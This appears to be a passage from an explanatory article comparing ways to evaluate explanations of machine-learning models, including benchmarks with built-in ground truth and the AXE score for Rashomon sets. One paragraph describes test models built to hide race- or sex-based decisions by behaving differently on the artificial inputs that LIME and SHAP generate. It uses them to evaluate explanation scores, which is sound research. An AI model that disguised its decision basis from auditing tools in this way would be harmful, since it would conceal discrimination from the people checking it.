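Miró-Nicolau and colleagues recommend combining the existing benchmarks in a single framework. This would make results easier to compare, but the framework should give separate scores for truth about the data and truth about the model. In the example with the coloured bars, averaging the two scores would give a heatmap of the shape the same result as a heatmap of the bar.

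Some benchmarks offer a compromise between trained and hand-built networks. Several arrange photographs of different classes in a grid and measure how much of the heatmap for one class falls on that class's photograph. A version by Rao and colleagues modifies the network so that the predictions for different classes can't influence one another. The tester then knows more about what each prediction depends on without having to set all the weights by hand.

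### Telling apart models that predict alike

A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) ask whether explanations, and the scores used to judge them, can distinguish between such models. They object to benchmarks with one fixed answer per input, because these give the best score to the same explanation whichever model is being studied.

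Two models that make mostly similar predictions illustrate the objection. One weights two features 0.7 and 0.3, and the other weights them 0.5 and 0.3. Six published scores compare only the order or the signs of the features, so the same explanation counts as correct for both models. This shows that those scores are coarse, but it doesn't show that every ground truth hides differences between models, because a ground truth derived from a hand-built network's own weights would change with the weights.

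Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, a score that needs no ground truth. It is based on the idea that a good explanation should name features that predict the model's output. For each case in a table of data, AXE takes the features the explanation ranks highest and finds the most similar cases by those features alone. It then checks whether the model's outputs for those neighbours predict its output for the original case.

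One test of AXE used models designed to hide discrimination. These models base their decisions on race or sex when given real data, but behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) create, so that a harmless feature looks decisive. A good score should rate an explanation that names race or sex as better than one that names the harmless feature. Across ten such models, AXE never failed, while a score that changes the supposedly unimportant features failed seven times and one that changes the supposedly important features failed three times.

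AXE would not solve the problem of the shape and the bar, though. In a table with one column for shape and another for bar colour, either column alone predicts the label perfectly. AXE would give both "shape" and "bar" a perfect score as explanations of either network, because it uses only the data and the predictions, which are the same for both networks.

Rawal and colleagues want scores to ignore how a model behaves on inputs unlike the real data, because that behaviour fooled LIME and SHAP. But the two networks give different answers only on pictures unlike any in the training set, such as a square with a blue bar. Anyone who rules out such pictures has to look inside the networks to tell them apart. Sixt and colleagues instead altered the pictures in Two4Two, changing one feature at a time to measure what their trained network relied on.
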